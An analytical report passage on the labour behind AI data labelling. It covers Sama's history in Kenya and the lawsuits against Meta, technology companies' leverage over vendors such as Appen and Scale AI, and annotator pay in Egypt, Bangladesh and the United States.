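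A carmaker could hardly label 10,000 street scenes this way, but it could hold a workshop with a few dozen annotators while writing the label scheme, before sending out most of the work.

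## Sama in Kenya, from 2008 to liquidation in 2026

An outsourcing firm can put annotators in touch with the client, as the one in Buenos Aires sometimes did, but it also depends on that client for income. The best-documented example is Sama, which employed people in East Africa to label data and moderate posts for American companies. Leila Janah founded it in San Francisco in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. It later became a for-profit company, lost a major contract with Meta in April 2026 and was in liquidation by November.

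### Digital work as a way out of poverty

Samasource practised what development organisations call impact sourcing. It hired young people from poor neighbourhoods, trained them and paid them formal wages funded by ordinary commercial contracts. After a year or two they were supposed to leave for better jobs and make room for others. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Samasource about $1.6 million for its work in Kenya between 2009 and 2015, according to Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. In 2013 the foundation also pledged nearly $100 million to a wider programme of digital jobs in Africa. Vota himself promoted impact sourcing in 2011, but now thinks its backers overlooked how much the jobs depended on a few clients.

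In 2017 Samasource told a meeting in New York that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. It wanted workers to leave within two years, so the claim depended on tracing former workers. An audit the year before had found that only 32% of the former workers it sampled had completed the company's follow-up survey. A case study hosted by the World Bank used the same survey design to claim that 85% of former workers had kept working or studying. If 32 out of 100 former workers reply and 85% of those are working or studying, that is 27 people. The outcomes of the other 68 are unknown, and people with good news may have been more likely to reply.

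Samasource also said at the meeting that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. Clients told researchers that the social benefit was "the cherry on top". A firm whose clients feel that way can't easily raise its prices to pay higher wages.

Muldoon and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, after visiting Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda. They reported low wages, insecure work and strict discipline, and argued that competition pushes such firms to limit their social benefits to protect profits. They thought organised workers, campaigners or regulators could counter this pressure. Pidoux and colleagues recall that Fairwork, a research project that rates employers, found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama. Fairwork also acknowledged that managers had engaged with its findings and promised improvements.

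### What a job at Sama was worth

Sama also agreed to a much better test of its promise than the survey of former workers. For *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (2021), Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft randomly divided 1,115 applicants for Sama's training course into three groups. The 281 people in the control group received nothing, 286 could take the ten-day course, and 548 could take the course and were then referred for a job at Sama's Nairobi office.

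After about two and a half years, the people with a referral earned 37% more a month than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was larger for women (60%) than for men (26%). The course alone brought no significant gain, and women who took only the course were still earning less than women in the control group.

Only about half of those with a referral worked at Sama, so the gain for people who got a job there must have been well above 37%, and around 75% if the referral did nothing for the others. But the referral group also worked 22% more hours than the control group. Dividing 1.37 by 1.22 gives a rough estimate of 12% more per hour, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having steady work at all. Sixty per cent of the applicants had been unemployed at the start.

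Entry-level staff received an average of $301 a month, including benefits, for 22 nine-hour shifts. Atkin and colleagues call this generous because it was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. It also works out at $1.52 an hour, so Sama's defenders and critics were often describing the same wage. Janah argued that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets", which is hard to believe of one employer in a city of more than four million people.

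People who had left Sama still earned more than the control group, which fits the promise that the job would lead to something better. This comparison is weaker because people did not leave at random, and some presumably left for a good offer. As Vota points out, they also left one at a time, while Sama was hiring for a large contract. The trial therefore couldn't show what would happen if a client left and everyone working for it needed a job in the same month.

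### Reading for OpenAI

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, according to Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation in TIME. OpenAI wanted a program that could recognise descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, so it could filter them out of its training data and its chatbot's answers. Sama's staff read and labelled passages to train the program.

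OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo found that the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on their seniority and performance, or 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid. Sama answered that they could earn up to $3.74, and that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality analysts. If an ordinary employee cost Sama around $1.50 an hour including benefits, as in the trial, about $11 remained for other costs and any profit. Outsiders can't tell how much was profit without Sama's accounts for the project.

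Sama and the workers also disagreed about the workload. Employees told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them longer than 1,000 words, while Sama put the number at 70. A labeller would have had about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70.

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a particularly graphic passage. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful, partly because they had to meet their targets. Sama replied that its staff could have individual and group sessions with licensed therapists. OpenAI said it took the workers' mental health seriously and had understood that they could refuse content without penalty. It also said Sama was responsible for their pay and counselling. Four people are too few to show how common the harm was among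 the roughly three dozen who did the work.

In February 2022 Sama collected a sample of 1,400 images for a separate OpenAI project, some of which were illegal to possess in the United States. Sama blamed instructions that OpenAI had added after the work began. OpenAI said that it had never asked for illegal material and that there had been a miscommunication. Sama then ended all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to expire. As a result, most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

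### Moderating Facebook

Sama's relationship with Meta, Facebook's owner, was longer and more important to Sama. Meta first hired Sama to label data in 2017. In February 2019 Meta announced a centre in Nairobi where Sama's staff would review Facebook posts from across sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies.

Sama recruited moderators from several countries for their language skills. One of them, Wabe, had taught science to university students before he joined, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Another, Daniel Motaung, came from South Africa in 2019. His lawyers say that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants that they would be watching disturbing videos. TIME reported that some moderators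 earned as little as $1.50 an hour for viewing rapes and murders. Doctors later diagnosed Motaung with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression.

Motaung tried to form a trade union, and Sama dismissed him. The company said he had bullied and coerced his colleagues, but in his dismissal letter it also accused him of putting its relationship with Facebook at "great risk".

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and cut about 200 jobs. Meta moved the work to the Nairobi office of Majorel, an outsourcing company based in Luxembourg. Moderators who applied to Majorel for the same jobs said it had blacklisted them because they had worked for Sama.

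### Whether Meta can be sued as an employer

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. Another 43 moderators brought a second case in March 2023 over the dismissals and the alleged blacklisting, and the case grew to cover about 185 people. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya and did no business there, and that it "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer. His lawyers answered that Sama had acted as Meta's agent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and dealt closely with its staff, while Meta's software measured their screen time. The lawyers offered this control through software, a kind Aneesh had found in India, as evidence that Meta was in charge.

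In the first ruling, on 6 February 2023, Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case because doing so would be premature (JURIST, *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue*, 2023). On 20 April, in the group case, another labour court judge ruled that the court could hear the claims against Meta. Neither judge had to decide who had employed the moderators.

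On 2 June, Justice Byram Ongaya went much further, ruling that Meta "owned the job" and was the moderators' principal employer, while Sama was only its agent and manager, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*. He considered it irrelevant whether Meta had provided the work directly or through another company. If that reasoning had stood, other technology companies could have become responsible for people on their contractors' payrolls.

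Kenya's Court of Appeal gave two judgments on 20 September 2024. In one, it dismissed Meta's challenges to the February and April rulings, so Meta remains a defendant (Court of Appeal, 2024). In the other, it set aside Ongaya's orders. The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports that the appeal judges objected to his making final orders at a preliminary stage. The moderators can still try to prove at trial that Meta employed them, but they no longer have a ruling that it did.

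The cases have been slow to reach trial. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. In December 2024 TIME expected both cases to go to trial the following year, but in February 2026 the labour court postponed another ruling in Motaung's case. A month later Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, counted three lawsuits against Meta still under way in Kenya.

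### A bill to protect the clients

Kenya's president, William Ruto, wanted outsourcing to provide jobs for the country's many unemployed young people, and he saw the lawsuits as a threat. He said at a public meeting in December 2024 that Sama had planned to move to Uganda because Kenyans were "giving them trouble". He promised that a new law would prevent anyone from taking outsourcing companies to court again.

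According to TIME's reading of the text, the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 would still let workers sue an outsourcing company but would stop them from bringing its client into the case. It would have protected Meta, but not Sama, in a case like Motaung's. The Senate majority leader, who drafted the bill, said "industry players" had asked for the change but did not name them. Meta said it had not advocated for the change.

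By September 2025 the Senate had passed the bill, and tech workers had asked the High Court to declare its passage unconstitutional. In their petition, they blamed intense lobbying by technology companies and their local contractors, according to Nderi (2025) in *Kenya*. The public has little means of checking such claims. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, report an investigation that found at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the Kenyan state and global technology companies since 2023, and that the agreements and negotiations behind many of them were largely hidden.

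Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, doesn't expect the bill to stop the existing cases, because they rely on the Kenyan constitution as well as employment law. Workers who later bring an ordinary claim for unpaid wages might not have that protection. The bill's supporters reasonably worry about losing this work, since clients can move it to another country quite easily. But a country that competes by exempting clients from responsibility gives them less reason to choose a contractor that treats its workers well.

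### The end of the Meta contract

Sama had stopped moderating Facebook content, but it still labelled data for Meta's AI systems. On 16 April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operations, said that client programmes change "as is standard in our industry".

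Sama's workers said they had to review private videos recorded by people wearing Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta then ended the contract, saying that Sama had not met its standards, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. Hapa Kenya (2026) suggests that legal and regulatory pressure also played a part. The timing fits both explanations but does not prove why Meta left. If workers lost their jobs after revealing what Meta had asked them to watch, other annotators have good reason to keep quiet.

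As employees, these workers had more protection than the Venezuelans in Remotasks Plus. Kenyan law requires an employer to give notice of redundancy and pay at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. Someone with two years at Sama would receive about a month's pay, or roughly $300 at the average wage in the trial. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama also promised counselling and help with the transition. The severance pay may run out before they find new jobs, because more than a thousand people with similar experience are looking for work in the same city.

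Sama said in April that it would continue annotating data and evaluating AI models. On 9 November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) revealed a letter telling creditors that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

The letter's explanation appears to support Ruto's warning that lawsuits would cost Kenya jobs. But Sama's dependence on one client seems at least as important as the lawsuits, since the company kept operating for four years after Motaung sued it and then closed within seven months of losing the Meta contract. The lawsuits could also have made Meta more eager to leave and other clients more hesitant to sign.

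### Who can still pay

In a liquidation, a liquidator sells the company's assets and divides the money among its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders usually have first claim to any assets that secure their loans. People with an unfinished lawsuit are in a much weaker position, because no court has yet decided that the company owes them anything. The moderators sued a Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, so to be paid they would also need that company to have money left or its parent to be liable for its debts. Any of the 1,108 staff still owed redundancy pay would compete for the same assets.

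According to the Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, the roughly 185 moderators in the group case were seeking $1.6 billion, which is more than $8 million each. A court may award far less, but the full claim would have paid all 1,108 redundant workers the trial's average wage for about 400 years. Sama could therefore never have met it, even in its best years, although Meta could. Majorel's Kenyan company is also a party to the case, mainly because it allegedly refused to hire Sama's former moderators.

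The dispute over who employed the moderators will therefore affect whether they can collect any money. If they prove that Meta was their employer, or that Sama acted as its agent, Meta would have to pay, and it has the money to do so. If the court finds only Sama responsible, they could win and receive very little. Under the Senate's bill, workers in later cases would always face this risk, because they could sue only the contractor, which might no longer exist.

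Besides money, Motaung asked for an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office, which would achieve little if the office has closed. He also demanded that outsourced moderators receive the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, which could still matter to people who now do the work for other contractors. Nabiswa writes in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were still trying to hold the companies to account in November 2026.

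### Sama and the rest of the industry in Africa

Pidoux and colleagues wanted to know whether other African data workers had similar experiences. Three of the eight researchers worked for a Swiss university and a data rights organisation, and the other five belonged to the African Content Moderators Union. They compiled their map of 17 firms from company websites and what the union's members knew. The members' knowledge mattered because companies change their names and may call a moderator a "customer service representative" in the contract.

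The map's figure of 43 countries comes from the ten firms with active operations in Africa, some of which also run call centres and other services. The researchers had client information for only seven firms, whose clients included South African companies as well as Google and Meta. Some of the staff numbers can't be right. The map lists 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, and the 410,000 given for Teleperformance Nigeria looks like the group's worldwide staff.

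The union then sent a questionnaire to people in its network, and 81 replied. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 56 mentioned low pay, 54 high emotional stress and 52 fear of reprisals if they spoke up. Of those who reported their hours, more than 60% worked over eight a day. One moderator described nine-hour shifts with breaks of no more than five minutes. A manager had an hour of breaks but had to make his team complete 50 tasks a day.

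Contracts were often short, especially at Sama. Fourteen of the 15 people with contracts of less than three months had worked there, as had 18 of the 20 whose contracts had been renewed at least three times. Repeatedly renewing a three-month contract lets a company keep an experienced worker while remaining free to drop them when a client leaves.

Pay was usually below Kenya's national average of $590 a month. Pidoux and colleagues write that 42 of the 58 people who answered earned $500 or less, but they left out five who earned under $100. The correct number is 47, or 81%. Some of the lowest-paid respondents worked at Sama, as did all nine who earned more than $500.

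A union is likely to reach people with grievances, and 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed when they replied. Of the 68 who named an employer, 48 had worked for Sama. Nearly everyone who gave a location was in Kenya. Of the 81 respondents, 78 had been content moderators and only three had done nothing but label data. Pidoux and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory and don't claim that it is representative, yet they conclude that poor conditions were consistent across companies and countries, which their sample can't support. It does show that Motaung's complaints were common among the former moderators the union could reach.

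The pay figures also agree with the randomised trial better than one might expect. The largest group of respondents earned between $251 and $500 a month, which includes the trial's average of $301. Atkin and colleagues compared Sama's staff with other young applicants, most of whom had been out of work, while Pidoux and colleagues compared their respondents with the average Kenyan earner. A job at Sama could pay much more than its applicants would otherwise have earned and still pay only about half the national average.

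## Technology companies as buyers, part-owners and marketplaces, 2023 to 2026

Sama hired and paid its annotators in Nairobi, but Meta could cut off their work overnight. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a woman she calls Grace, who worked the night shift on Meta's AI systems. Grace clocked in with Sama's attendance software and then worked in Meta's programs. A Meta tracking system recorded her output and bathroom breaks. In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses were capturing intimate recordings. Around midnight on the day of the report, according to Grace, Meta cleared the queues that supplied her team's tasks.

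Grace is one anonymous witness, and neither company answered Arends. But the lawyers for Sama's moderators described a similar arrangement in their case against Meta. Because Meta owned the tools and supplied the tasks, it could influence Grace's work without giving her orders or dismissing her. A client also influences wages and targets through the price and deadline it agrees with the vendor, which has to staff the work to fit them.

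### Five kinds of supply chain

In *The governance of global value chains* (2005), Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon tried to explain why some buyers control their suppliers closely and others don't. They identified five types of relationship, based on how complicated the buyer's requirements are, whether the buyer can write them down fully, and whether suppliers can meet them without help.

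| Type | When it arises | How the buyer gets what it wants | Nearest case in labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Simple requirements, capable suppliers | It pays the going price, and either side can easily leave | Yes-or-no picture tasks on Mechanical Turk |
| Modular | Complicated requirements that fit in a specification, capable suppliers | It sends the specification, and the supplier uses its own equipment | A carmaker's order to Scale AI |
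| Relational | Complicated requirements that are hard to write down, capable suppliers | The two sides talk often and come to depend on each other | The Buenos Aires firm and its client of four years |
| Captive | Complicated requirements that fit in a specification, less capable suppliers | It gives detailed instructions and monitors closely, and the supplier can hardly leave | Sama's work for Meta |
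| Hierarchy | Complicated requirements that are hard to write down, no capable suppliers | It employs the people itself | Meta's own engineers labelling data |

In 2026, Meta drafted its own engineers to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt and that even Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". So people who label data as employees of the company that uses it don't necessarily have any say over the work.

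Large-volume labelling at an outsourcing firm fits the captive type best. Sama seems to have been captive because Meta owned the software and could buy the same work elsewhere. Gereffi and his colleagues thought suppliers became captive because they lacked ability, but that doesn't seem to have been Sama's difficulty, since Grace had been there for over a decade.

Cognizant, a capable American company that sells computer services around the world, stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, despite the considerable cost of leaving. Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, attributes this partly to bad publicity about its centre in Arizona. She also argues that Meta's control through software left Cognizant no way to move up to better-paid work. Cognizant could leave because it had plenty of other business. Its moderators in Hyderabad had less choice,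 and most moved to another large contractor. Ahmad writes that new employers in such transfers typically keep the same surveillance and low pay.

### SOMO's map of 30 vendors

Buyers rarely reveal which vendors they use, so it is hard to know how many vendors are in Sama's position. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they had used. Silva therefore compiled the list of at least 30 vendors that SOMO published in March 2026 from news reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications.

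She linked Amazon to 18 vendors, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. These three companies alone have 48 relationships with only 30 vendors, so many vendors must work for two or three of them at once. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States and nearly all the rest are elsewhere in the Global North, so the firms that take the orders and set the wages are mostly near the clients.

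Silva also found that a single client sometimes provided between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. A vendor could probably survive losing 14%, but a loss at the top of that range would nearly halve its revenue. The client risks much less. If Google divided its work equally among 15 vendors and dropped one, it would have to reassign less than 7% of the work. Telus, a Canadian vendor, lists the loss of major contracts among its business risks and warns that clients may push for lower prices.

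Because the list relies on public sources, it probably misses vendors that neither advertise their clients nor appear in the news, and the number of vendors doesn't show how much work each one did. The range of 14% to 48% comes from individual companies and doesn't show what is typical. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, repeats the 48% as a share of profits, but SOMO's figure is for revenue. SOMO has campaigned on the subject and urged regulators to stop Meta from buying into Scale AI, which is a reason to treat its conclusions about responsibility as an argument, though other researchers can check its list against the public record.

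Having several large clients doesn't necessarily protect a vendor, as the Australian company Appen found. According to SOMO, Appen worked for all five technology companies until one of them left.

### Google and Appen

Appen supplied Google with raters, people who judge search results and, later, chatbot answers. In 2019 Google said its contractors would have to pay their workers $15 an hour. Appen did not, according to workers' letters described by NBC Philadelphia. After months of organising with the Alphabet Workers Union, American raters on the project that became Gemini won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, which took effect in January 2023.

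According to KQED, Google told reporters that "our suppliers manage all employment terms for the raters", including pay and benefits. That is hard to reconcile with the $15 rule. Google had set a minimum wage for its suppliers' workers, even if it didn't make sure that Appen paid it.

On 20 January 2024 Google told Appen that it would end their contract on 19 March. Search Engine Roundtable reports that the notice came without warning and that Appen earned $82.8 million from Google in 2023. That was about 30% of Appen's total revenue of $273 million. Appen's shares, which had reached $42 in 2021, fell by as much as 41% in a day, to 27 Australian cents, according to Business News Australia.

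Appen's figures also show how a client can affect wages without discussing them. Its gross margin on Google's work, the revenue left after direct costs, was 26%, or about $21.5 million, which had to cover offices, permanent staff and any profit. If Google had demanded a 10% discount, Appen would have lost $8.3 million, well over a third of that margin. To keep the full $21.5 million, it would have had to cut its direct costs by 13.5%. If wages had fallen by the same percentage, a rater's $14.50 an hour would have become $12.54.

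After losing the contract, Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its own workforce by at least 100 people. The savings covered less than two thirds of the lost margin. Nobody outside the company knows how many raters lost their work, because they were independent contractors.

Google's notice to Appen referred to a "strategic review process". Google later said that it wanted to improve efficiency and would transfer the work to new suppliers, and Contxto describes a wider effort to streamline Google's vendors. It is unclear whether the workers' raise contributed to the decision. Dias writes that Google ended the contract after the workers had demanded more money, but the notice came a year after the raise, and the new rate of $14.50 was still below Google's own minimum.

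Appen was also losing business for other reasons. NBC Philadelphia notes that AI companies were spending far more on processors and less on Appen's services. This doesn't fully explain Google's decision, since Google still needed someone to do the work. The raise could have contributed by making Appen more expensive than its competitors, but testing that would require knowing which suppliers took over and what they charged. Silva's evidence shows how much damage the decision did, but not that Google was punishing the raters for organising.

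### Meta buys almost half of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, already a client of Scale AI, bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, valuing it at about $29 billion. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on more powerful AI. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta said the two companies would "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models".

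Meta's competitors had reason to worry, because a company that orders marking criteria for a chatbot reveals which answers the chatbot gets wrong and what it should learn next. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), Scale promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other clients' confidential information. Wang would stay on the board but have to withdraw from matters where he had a conflict of interest.

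Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, but Meta still has some influence over the company. By December 2026 Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). A rival of Meta that used Scale would have to trust Scale's internal rules, which it couldn't easily inspect.

Within days, Google, Scale's largest customer, made plans to leave. It had reportedly spent $150 million with Scale the year before. That would be about 17% of the $870 million in revenue that Scale reported for 2024, though Silva puts it at around 20%. Google had intended to spend $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in heise online's *After Meta entry*. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back.

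OpenAI left too, but its departure is weaker evidence of the deal's effect. A spokesperson told Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*) that OpenAI had already been reducing its use of Scale because it needed more specialised data. But just after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief had said the company meant to keep working with Scale. She may have been reassuring the market, or the deal may have speeded up a decision already under way.

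In July 2025 Scale dismissed 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. Jason Droege, who had taken over from Wang, said the labelling business had hired too many people too quickly, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment*. Silva attributes the cuts to the change in ownership and the loss of clients. Scale told her there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities".

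Scale's denial and Silva's evidence largely concern different people. "Contributors" are the annotators on Scale's platforms, whereas the best figures for job losses are for its own staff. Losing Google's orders probably affected those staff, and Droege's explanation doesn't rule this out, since a company with too few orders has too many people. It is harder to tell whether annotators had fewer tasks, because extra orders from Meta may have replaced some of Google's, and only Scale has the task and payment records needed to find out.

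Scale's total revenue rose to just under $1 billion in 2025, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026), but that doesn't settle the question either, because Droege had moved investment from labelling to building AI applications for large companies and governments. By July 2026 Scale expected the applications business to overtake the data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

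In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens more jobs in the team that prepares data for leading AI developers. It said it was restructuring the team and still investing in that business. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the developers the team has served, but this doesn't show that either had returned as a regular client. Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees by mid-2026, down from roughly 1,500 at the time of the deal.

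Other vendors benefited from Scale's losses. The chief executive of Labelbox expected "hundreds of millions" in new revenue, and Handshake reported that demand from leading AI developers had tripled overnight, according to the newsletter ARPU. Some developers also planned their own teams of expert labellers to keep their data in-house. An annotator might therefore find similar work with another vendor, but would have to start as a newcomer.

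Meta's investment was unusually large, but Silva found at least nine other data work companies that had received investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Google, for example, has held a stake in Labelbox since 2019 and gained a seat on its board.

### Buying human work from the cloud

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help their customers buy data work. All three rent out computing power and software over the internet, and a company that trains a model on their machines can use the same platform to find people to label its data or check its results.

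Amazon introduced its human-review service, Amazon Augmented AI, in 2020. An insurer that uses software to read claim forms, for example, can set the service to send a form to a person whenever the software's confidence score for a number is below 80%. The person then types in the number. Since Mechanical Turk closed, customers who want outside reviewers have had to rely on vendors from Amazon's marketplace.

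Microsoft has run the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), a platform for small tasks, for years. Workers reach it through accounts with vendors such as Appen, Clickworker and OneForma. Google's cloud business works with Labelbox, whose platform Alignerr provides people to evaluate AI systems.

| Service | Vendors that Silva names | What the company checks | What Silva could not find |
|---|---|---|---|
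| Amazon's marketplace | Cogito, iMerit, Quadrant | Cybersecurity, technical controls and whether staff sign confidentiality agreements | Any check on pay or workers' rights |
| Microsoft's UHRS and Azure Marketplace | Appen, Clickworker and OneForma on UHRS; iSoftStone and Quadrant on Azure | Microsoft "periodically reviews" its Azure list and may remove vendors | The criteria for these reviews, or any check on working conditions |
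| Google Cloud | Labelbox, through Alignerr | Silva reports no published criteria | Any check on working conditions |

A company may well run unpublished checks, so the last column doesn't prove that nobody at Amazon, Google or Microsoft looks at wages. But customers can't take working conditions into account if the marketplace gives no information about them. An insurer choosing between two vendors can compare their security and price, which favours the cheaper one even if the insurer would have paid a little more to have the workers treated better.

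A marketplace can also set conditions for how vendors deal with their staff. Amazon, for example, requires vendors to provide evidence that their staff have signed confidentiality agreements. It could likewise require evidence of the lowest effective hourly pay as a condition of listing, although this would take more work because vendors would have to record unpaid time.

### Supplier standards and what outsiders can check

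The technology companies answer that they have rules for their suppliers. Amazon referred SOMO to its Supply Chain Standards, which it says apply to all suppliers of goods or services. Suppliers must keep working conditions safe and "treat workers with dignity and respect". Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically. Microsoft went further by assessing the human rights risks in its AI supply chain, and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers.

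Microsoft's assessment matters because it agrees with much of what critics had reported. Silva found too little public information to judge whether the assessment helped anyone. An outsider would need to know which vendors Microsoft uses and how pay and conditions changed at each.

Amazon's standards cover suppliers to Amazon and its subsidiaries, but it is also unclear whether they cover vendors that use its marketplace to sell to other companies, such as insurers. Even for direct suppliers, outsiders can't check whether the standards are met unless they know who the suppliers are. When SOMO asked Scale AI about its relationship with Amazon, Scale would not confirm that it had one.

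The best independent evidence comes from Fairwork's ratings, but they covered only four of SOMO's 30 vendors. All four scored below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and only one protected workers' freedom to organise. Scale AI called parts of Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective" and said it had safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Appen said it had since introduced rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage for all contributors. Four companies are too few to represent the industry, but a technology company that used any of them had reason to ask about pay and working conditions there.

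Outsiders could test Google's $15 rule much more easily than wording such as "dignity and respect", because the rule gave an exact amount to compare wages with. The raters also knew both their pay and the client's name, so they could show that Appen was breaking the rule. Their pay went up after they organised.

Many workers don't know whose standards apply to them. Dias found a project on Telus' platform called "Spoofy Doo" that didn't name the client and offered Egyptians $50 to record videos resembling security camera footage. SOMO lists Google among Telus' largest clients, but that doesn't show Google ordered the videos. Someone with a complaint about the project could write to Telus, but wouldn't know which technology company's rules to cite.

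## Pay and security for annotators and hired experts, 2023 to 2026

Telus offered Egyptians $50 for its "Spoofy Doo" videos, nearly as much as the average data worker in Egypt made on platforms in a month. In late 2026, recruiters were offering some American lawyers $400 an hour to train AI models. This advertised rate is not directly comparable with the Egyptian monthly income, because lawyers earn it only if a vendor hires them and only while the project lasts.

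### Short hours in Egypt

For *Data Work in Egypt* (2025), Raymond, Neveux and colleagues posted a questionnaire as a task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024, and 639 people completed it. Respondents earned an average of 2,793 Egyptian pounds ($58.76) a month from platform work. That was 40% of the minimum wage of 7,000 pounds a month and 30% of the average salary, which was about 9,200 pounds in 2025.

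Much of the gap comes from short hours. Respondents spent about 12 hours a week on the platforms and made $1.22 an hour, more than the national average of $1.01. At that rate, 40 paid hours a week would bring in about $211 a month, above the average salary of $195. Not everyone wanted that many hours, since nearly half had another job, usually full-time. But three quarters said they needed the platform money to pay their bills, and workers complained that tasks came irregularly.

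A few high earners pull up the average. Nearly half of the respondents had made less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had made more than $300. The researchers also grouped respondents by how much their earnings varied over three months, and the largest group had swings bigger than their own average income. This may slightly overstate the variation, because the researchers counted any missing month as zero.

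The hourly figure is uncertain. Earning $58.76 a month for 12.3 hours of work a week comes to about $1.10 an hour, but elsewhere Raymond and colleagues report that women earned an average of $49 and men $54 "in the three months prior" to the survey. Workers made about a dollar an hour if those are monthly averages, but only about 33 cents if they are totals for the three months.

Raymond and colleagues also call hourly rates "frozen" since 2018, when the International Labour Organization reported an average of $4.43. That average came from a survey of 75 countries, so comparing it with rates in Egypt alone can't show whether Egyptian rates have stayed the same or fallen.

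Workers also had trouble getting their money. One said Clickworker held each payment for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, which passed it on at the start of the next month. Another 120 people used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them.

### Unpaid learning in Bangladesh

An hourly rate also leaves out the money and effort workers spend getting started. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers and trainers in Dhaka and Jashore and sat in on almost 60 hours of training classes. People in poor communities regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job. Some rented computers in internet cafés to do it, followed video lessons in languages they barely knew and copied the profiles of successful freelancers.

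Many then took dozens of badly paid jobs to build a rating. Some posed as Americans, using borrowed identity documents and software that masked their location. Others hid a WhatsApp number inside an image so a client could hire them directly and avoid the platform's fee. Confidentiality agreements stopped workers from showing finished work to new clients, so someone with years of experience could look like a beginner.

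Only 15 of the 34 participants had done data annotation, and most combined several kinds of work, such as web development and graphic design. The study is therefore better evidence of how people enter and survive in this market than of what annotators typically earn. Rahman and Sultana recruited some participants through training centres, so the sample probably includes more trainers than a random one would.

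### Waiting for work in the United States

American annotators earn far more but also lose time to waiting. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Median pay was $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. That comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks, compared with $15,080 for a full-time job at the federal minimum wage.

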